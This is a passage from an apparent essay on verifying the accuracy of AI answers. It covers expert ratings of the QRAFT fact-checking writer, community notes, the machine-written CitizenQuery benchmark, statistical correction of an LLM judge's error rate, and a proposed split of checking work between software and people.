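| GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt | 3.91 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
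| Storm, a system for writing Wikipedia-style articles | 3.50 | 3.29 | 2.00 |

The fact-checkers' main complaint was that QRAFT collected relevant facts without turning them into an argument. One article reported how much carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels but never explained what this meant for the claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. Articles sometimes presented a finding as generally true when it held only in a particular context. They also included unnecessary details and repeated points that several sources made, whereas an expert would make each point once and cite all the sources.

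The fact-checkers said that a finished QRAFT draft didn't save them much time, because they would have to check every argument against its source. They were more interested in a tool they could direct at each stage. QRAFT used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may write much better articles, but faster writing won't help much if the expert still has to check all of it.

In the same study, an LLM judge gave QRAFT 4.56 for presenting evidence, while professionals gave it 3.45. The judge scored articles on 1,227 claims and the professionals on 12, so the exact gap isn't reliable. Still, a developer who had only the judge's score would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

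Struß and colleagues, several of whom worked on QRAFT, have since turned article writing into a public competition. Most of the main score depends on whether citations support the text and whether the article uses all the evidence. The rest depends on whether the expert's article supports what the software wrote. An article like the one on carbon dioxide could do well on all three measures without explaining the verdict.

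### Community notes and sorting by stakes

Social media companies have tried handing some of the work to users. On X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since 2025, language models have also been allowed to draft notes, but people still rate them. Meta has replaced its American fact-checking partnerships with a similar system.

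Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, asked 29 professional fact-checkers about community notes. One called them "a good idea that has been badly implemented". The interviewees liked the wider coverage, and some used notes to spot claims that were gaining attention. But they said notes often arrive too late, especially on divisive subjects, where contributors may never reach the required agreement. They also worried about a vocal minority of contributors, anonymous authors and volunteers who lose interest.

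Many of them favoured dividing the work by stakes. Volunteers would handle claims that need no expertise, such as an old photograph presented as new, and claims that somebody has already fact-checked. Professionals would take claims that are bitterly contested, need specialist knowledge or could cause harm. In the model Bozkurt and colleagues propose, AI first decides where a claim goes, and volunteers can pass it on to a professional.

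Fact-checkers have an obvious interest in keeping their own role, and interviews can't show whether such a system would work. The idea that professionals and volunteers need each other does have some outside support. Bozkurt and colleagues cite research finding that community notes often relied on professional fact-checks for difficult claims, so a platform that drops the professionals may also make its volunteers' notes worse.

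Community notes can't be copied directly to chatbots because no crowd sees a private answer. Sorting claims by stakes is easier to copy, and OpenAI already does something similar when it tests models on a separate set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. For AI answers, though, potential harm and difficulty should be separate labels. The maximum dose of a common medicine is high-stakes but easy to look up, while the origin of a folk song may be harmless but very hard to settle. A person should check any claim that could do enough harm, and that person should be a specialist if the claim is also difficult.

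The AI that sorts the claims can also make mistakes. If it labels a dangerous claim harmless, no professional will see that claim, so people need to check a random sample of the ones it labels harmless.

### Benchmarks written by a machine

Software can also write the questions and the answer key. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen language model text from 2,781 pages of the British government's website, gov.uk. The model wrote 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on matters such as benefits, tax and childcare. Each question has an imagined asker with an age, education level and region, and the researchers used posts from sites such as Reddit to make the wording sound natural.

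The resulting benchmark covers far more than people could by hand, with questions on 139 subjects. Niwa and colleagues' dataset has 85 questions, and Full Fact's daily test has 22. A large set also reduces chance error. With the 7,355 questions that Majithia and colleagues used for most models, which are only part of the benchmark, a developer could estimate a 20% failure rate to within about one percentage point, compared with about 8.5 points for a set of 85 questions.

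However, adding more questions doesn't fix mistakes in the answer key. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs twice. Even if a sample of that size contained no mistakes, up to about 3% of the whole collection, or roughly 660 pairs, could still be wrong. Government rules also have many conditions, such as different treatment for people under 18 or without British citizenship, and the model could easily drop one when it condensed a page into a short answer. A chatbot that correctly included the missing condition would then lose marks.

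The scoring looks generous in places. Answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 contained on average 16.6 more claims than the answer key, yet their average score was 0.87 out of 1. The score combines precision and recall, so reaching 0.87 requires a precision of at least 0.77. Answers in the key average about 500 characters, which might hold ten facts. A typical Claude answer would then contain about 27 claims, and the judge would have found support for about 20 of them in those ten facts. Some of the claims may restate the same fact, and individual answers can differ a lot from the average. But the judge, a small Llama model, may also have accepted claims that the key doesn't mention.

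That Llama model was also one of the eleven under test. It averaged 0.84, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 0.82 and ChatGPT 5.2 at 0.81, and Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. The evidence for this is mixed, because ChatGPT 5.2 had the higher median and its average came from only 500 questions. Using a judge that wasn't being tested would have avoided this doubt.

Machine-made benchmarks are easier to update when facts change. Majithia and colleagues expect parts of theirs to go out of date almost immediately, and are building software to update it as gov.uk changes. Replacing a hand-checked label means paying people again. A developer could use a large machine-made benchmark to find subjects where a model seems weak, then have people check the questions and answers on those subjects before drawing conclusions.

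### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

An imperfect judge can still give a good estimate of an error rate if the developer knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose it flags 20% of all claims as false. Experts have found that it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. The flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

share flagged = catch rate × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

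Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The estimated share of false claims is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%. Among 1,000 claims, about 143 are false, and the judge catches 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 true claims, which brings the total flagged to 200. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

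The correction assumes the experts are right. If they miss the same errors as the judge, they will overestimate its catch rate, and the corrected error rate will be too low.

The formula also assumes that the judge performs as well on the new claims as it did on the experts' sample. Training a model against the judge is likely to break this assumption, because the errors that remain are the ones the judge misses. If the judge flags 12% of claims after training, the formula gives an error rate of 2.9% with the old rates. But if the catch rate has fallen to 40%, the real figure is 6.7%. A change of subject or language can have the same effect. Sometimes the result is impossible, which shows that the old rates no longer apply. For example, if the judge flags 1% of claims, a false-alarm rate of 10% produces a negative error rate.

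Comparing models requires measuring the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate separately for each one. Suppose the judge flags 20% of each model's claims and has a 10% false-alarm rate on both. If it catches 80% of one model's errors but only 60% of the other's, their real error rates are about 14% and 20%.

The safest way to avoid relying on old rates is to draw a new expert sample for every model and every important test. Experts check some claims that the judge flagged and some that it passed, choosing at random within each group. The developer then weights the results by the size of the groups:

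error rate = share flagged × share of flagged claims that are false + share passed × share of passed claims that are false

In the example, 57% of the flagged claims and 3.6% of the passed claims are false, which again gives 14% overall. If experts check 200 flagged claims and 400 passed ones, the margin of error is about two percentage points, or somewhat more if many of the claims come from the same answers. Checking these 600 claims at $7.50 each costs $4,500. Without the judge, experts would need to check nearly 1,200 random claims for the same precision, so the judge roughly halves their work. The developer also has to decide beforehand how to count claims that the experts can't settle.

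Neither formula shows which individual claims are false. In the example, 43% of the judge's flags are false alarms, so training that penalizes a model for each flag will often penalize it for true claims. The corrected rate is reliable enough to compare models or track progress, but the correction doesn't improve the judge's grades for training.

### Who should do what

A developer could divide the work like this:

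| Job | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Split answers into claims and find evidence | All answers | Check a random sample |
| Give a first verdict | All claims | Check random samples of flagged and passed claims, with new samples for each model |
| Sort claims by possible harm | All claims | Check every claim marked harmful in test and training sets, and a sample of the rest |
| Write large benchmarks and keep them current | Questions and draft answers | Check a sample, and every item behind a serious finding |
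| Decide the gold labels that test the judge | Suggest evidence after people give a first verdict | Decide every label |
| Define harm and settle disputes about the rubric | | Always |

Checking every potentially harmful claim is relatively inexpensive. If 1% of a million training answers contain one such claim each, people have 10,000 claims to check, at a cost of about $75,000. Paying specialists would raise the cost, but it would still be tiny compared with the $85 million for checking everything. This approach depends on the sorting software missing few harmful claims, so people also have to check a sample of the rest.

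This arrangement works for tests and training sets, where verdicts aren't needed immediately. But someone who asks a chatbot for a medicine dose reads the answer seconds later, before any person could check it. The developer therefore has to check in advance, by testing the model heavily on high-stakes questions. Where the model still fails too often, it can decline to answer or send the user to an official source.
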